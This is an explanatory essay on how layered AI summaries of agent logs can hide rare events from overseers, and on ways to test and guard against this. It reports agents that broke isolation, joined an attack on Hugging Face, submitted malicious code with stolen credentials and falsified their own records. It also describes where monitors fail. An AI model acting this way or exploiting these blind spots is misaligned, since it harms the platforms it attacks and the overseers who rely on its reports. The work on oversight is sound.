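Anthropic uses layered summaries to look for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A model first condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a few hundred tokens. It then summarises many of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and cites representative interactions. This second layer can reveal misuse that looks harmless in any single interaction, such as generating fake clicks on adverts.

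Anthropic staff compared first-layer summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough, counting those with minor faults. The second layer was harder to assess. Reviewers read the cited interactions and a random sample of others only if they agreed that the summary pointed to possible misuse. This method shows whether a summary was right to suggest misuse, but it can't find misuse that a summary made look routine.

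Clio, another Anthropic system, groups conversations from many users by topic and writes a title and summary for each group (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). To protect privacy, it discards groups with too few users or conversations, which can remove a unique case. Such a case can also end up in a large group of roughly similar conversations, where an analyst sees only the group's title and summary. Both may be accurate for the group but still hide the unusual case, much as a frequency swap would.

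In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the correct broad categories with 94% accuracy. This is good evidence that Clio describes common uses accurately, but it doesn't show whether rare uses stay visible.

### Descriptions of a model's internal activity

Overseers can also read descriptions of what is happening inside a model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another model's internal numbers in writing, and a third to reconstruct the numbers from that description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

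The descriptions often got the theme right but the specifics wrong. For example, a description of a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king from that dynasty whom the passage never mentioned. The researchers don't say whether such names tend to be the more famous ones, so we can't tell how many of these errors come from replacing a rare name with a common one.

The researchers found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Looking for repeated claims is sensible for identifying a theme, but it could lead a reader to dismiss a rare detail that appears only once. If a description names something in the model's input, the reader can check the input. The input can't confirm a claim about what the model suspects, so the researchers looked for support from other methods, such as changing the prompt or inspecting the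 training data.

### METR's investigation of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the researchers had six days on site to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long.

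They relied heavily on AI-written summaries. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. The researchers checked the work in several ways:

- They read many messages and selected parts of many transcripts. The analysis agents had chosen most of these parts, but the researchers also read some random ones.
- They drew 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the action that sent each one. It found the action for 93 and a likely sender for another six.
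- They estimated when actions took place and compared 20 of these estimates with exact times from OpenAI. The estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

The second check showed that the transcripts covered nearly all the relevant agents, and the third showed that the timeline was roughly right. Neither tested whether the summaries described events correctly. The researchers depended on their own reading for that, and both the logs and the analyses were hard to interpret. METR acknowledges that the researchers had to defer substantially to the analysis agents.

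They did catch some errors. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

A third error comes closest to retelling a rare event as a routine one. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers had another analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first account might have *overstated* the problem. This second opinion from the same model made the summary look more reliable than it was. METR attributes the error to GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent adoption of the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so it may have nothing to do with how rare the event was.

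METR expects that other errors remain. It also says that people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

### Why a swap could do more harm here

An overseer often reads a summary to find out whether anything went wrong, whereas a hospital that receives an incident report already knows that something did. If the summary replaces an unusual event with a routine one, the overseer sees neither the event nor a reason to check the log.

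Layers add to the risk. Suppose each of three layers keeps a rare detail 90% of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

About 73% of rare details reach the top, and the other 27% have been swapped, dropped or made vague. For 90% to reach the top through three layers, each layer would have to keep about 96.5%.

Some systems have many more than three steps. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) describes a security tool that summarises the first segment of a log, then updates the summary with each later segment. After ten summaries at the same 90% rate, only 35% of the details from the first segment would remain.

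This arithmetic assumes that each layer is equally likely to lose any detail that reaches it. The true survival rate could be higher, because a detail that is prominent in the first layer may be more likely to survive the next. It could also be lower, because upper layers often have to fit more material into less space.

The second calculation concerns alarms that count events across many reports. Suppose a company receives 2,000 reports on its agents' work. Accurate reports would name the backup store, a component that agents rarely touch, in 12 cases and the temporary folder in 300. If the summariser swaps 30% of the references to the backup store for the temporary folder, the expected number left is:

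12 × 0.7 = 8.4

An alarm set to go off at 10 reports would usually not go off. If the swaps are independent, at least 10 of the 12 references would remain in the summaries only about 25% of the time. The count for the temporary folder would rise from 300 to about 304, a change nobody would notice.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

Summarisers may be more likely to include striking events. METR worried that its analysis agents had exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the attackers were, and had been too charitable about their motives. A summariser with this bias would probably mention the loss of the only backup, but would be less likely to mention an event that matters but sounds dull, such as a small change to a setting.

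Summarisers can also be instructed to flag anomalies. Anthropic's summariser had a list of possible harms and an instruction to flag others. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list. This was a success, although such purchases are easy to recognise as dangerous.

A general request can miss less obvious events. The METR researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for deception, but the first search missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. After the researchers found examples, they ran a search specifically for tampering, which, with follow-up analysis, identified at least 96 transcripts with falsified records.

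The summariser also needs a description of what the agent was supposed to do. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that some behaviour is anomalous only in relation to the task or its safety requirements. Deleting a backup, for example, is normal for an agent whose job is to remove old backups.

Having several models summarise the same log might catch rare events that one model would miss. If three summarisers each miss a rare event 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). That figure rises to 30% if they share a bias that makes them fail on the same events.

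The models' biases are probably partly shared. All the models tested on TrapQA missed some of the same questions, which suggests some shared bias. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin found that text from six models, each made by a different company, followed the same general word-frequency curve. This is weak evidence of a shared bias in summaries, because human writing follows a similar curve and two models can fit it while using different words.

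### What recent evaluations measure

None of the 2025–2026 evaluations covered here measures how often summaries of agent logs replace a rare event with a common one, though some measure related errors.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, studied the summaries that agents use as memory. When an agent's history becomes too long, a model replaces the older part with a summary, which becomes part of the input for the next summary. They examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote during simulated tasks with everyday apps. They used another model to check whether the results of the agent's actions or the previous summary supported each entry.

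| Type of entry | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Tasks still to do | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Unanswered user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

These percentages are upper limits, because the checking model tended to reject supported entries. In addition, many unsupported entries were plans or interpretations, which the log could not have contained.

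The test has a serious gap for layered summaries because it accepts the previous summary as support. If the first summary replaces a rare detail with a common one, the second could repeat the error and still count as supported. The test also doesn't check what the summaries leave out.

Some errors turned a specific instruction into a more ordinary one. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary recorded this as sending the friend the film list, and the agent sent every title. Of 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, 15 followed an entry that had changed the meaning of the task in some way. They did not test whether the new meaning was the more common one.

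*SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tested 14 models on summarizing logs of computer-system failures rather than logs of AI agents. The 90 artificial logs were based on real incidents and averaged 56,000 entries. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.73 out of 1. The strongest models were nearly perfect at the overall diagnosis but usually scored only 0.7 to 0.8 on the timeline and the supporting evidence. The main problem in GPT-5.4's worst-supported summaries was that the model left out or misread critical evidence.

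Real logs may be harder to summarise without frequency swaps, because a few kinds of entry dominate them, whereas the artificial logs were more evenly mixed. The models were also told to look for an incident, and an overseer's summariser may not be.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find important decisions that an agent had not drawn to the user's attention. In one part of the test, they planted 500 software changes that contradicted the documentation but passed the existing tests. One change made a program accept similar answers when it should have accepted only exact ones. No model scored above 0.73 out of 1 on any of the three measures for these changes.

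The researchers then organised the evidence into groups linked to the original code and documents. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's scores from 0.43 to 0.57 on one measure and from 0.46 to 0.67 on another, but did not change its score on the third. The result supports giving reviewers links to the source, although the planted changes were in the software, not in a summary of it.

### Keeping summaries tied to the log

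Each claim in a summary should link to the exact log lines behind it, and a program should copy in the identifiers, such as file names and commands. The backup entry would then read:

> The agent deleted temporary files to free disk space (step 3,112: /backups/customers.db).

The description is still wrong, but a reviewer can detect the swap from the file name. Min and Chen found a low rate of unsupported identifiers, which suggests that models already handle identifiers better than other kinds of entry. In a layered system, the links and identifiers must lead back to the original log, because the previous summary could contain the same mistake.

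Reviewers tend to open the links beside surprising claims. They should also open a random sample of the links beside routine claims, where a swap would be easy to miss.

Alarms should count events in the logs themselves where possible. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes how software can search logs for particular phrases, error messages and actions without a language model. In the example with 2,000 reports, a program that searched the logs for changes to the backup store would find all 12 and set off the alarm. This works only for events that someone thought to search for.

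The software that prepares a log for summarising needs checking too. According to *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log-analysis research, many systems select important evidence, such as errors and representative lines, and then write the summary from it. A line that occurs once in 50,000 lines is not representative, so the software may remove it before the summariser runs. One remedy is to also pass on every type of line that occurs only a few times.

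### Audits and planted events

As with an incident report, an audit should start from the source. The reviewer picks random stretches of the full log, lists the events that matter, and looks for each one in every layer of the summary. METR worked in a similar direction, from the raw data to the transcripts, when it searched for the senders of 100 random messages.

Random audits work well for estimating how often common errors occur, but they often miss rare ones. In the earlier example, about 4 of the 2,000 reports contain a swap. If the company checks 100 random reports in full against their logs, it has only about a 19% chance of including at least one of the four.

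Planting rare events solves this problem, because the tester knows where they are. The tester adds them to copies of real logs, runs the copies through the whole system and measures *recall*, the share of planted events that the final summary reports correctly. As in the paired test described earlier, a second set of copies of the same logs should contain common events in the same places.

The planted events should be plausible and undramatic, because a summariser that reports a stolen password may still miss a changed setting. They should also vary in kind, because good recall for deleted backups is a poor guide to recall for other events. The test copies need clear labels outside the text the summariser reads, so nobody mistakes a planted event for a real one.

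Suppose the company plants 100 events, and 85 remain after the first layer, 78 after the second and 70 after the third. Recall is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 78%. Half the losses occur in the first layer, so the company should improve that layer first. The tester should also sort the 30 losses into swaps, omissions and vague wording, because a swap misleads the reader, while an omission may leave a visible gap.

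The company can use the recall figure to adjust an alarm that has to rely on summaries. If about 70% of events survive, 10 real events will produce about 7 reports, so the alarm should sound at 7 reports instead of 10. With 12 real events and independent losses, the lower threshold raises the alarm's chance of sounding from about 25% to 88%. It will also cause more false alarms, which someone will have to check against the logs.
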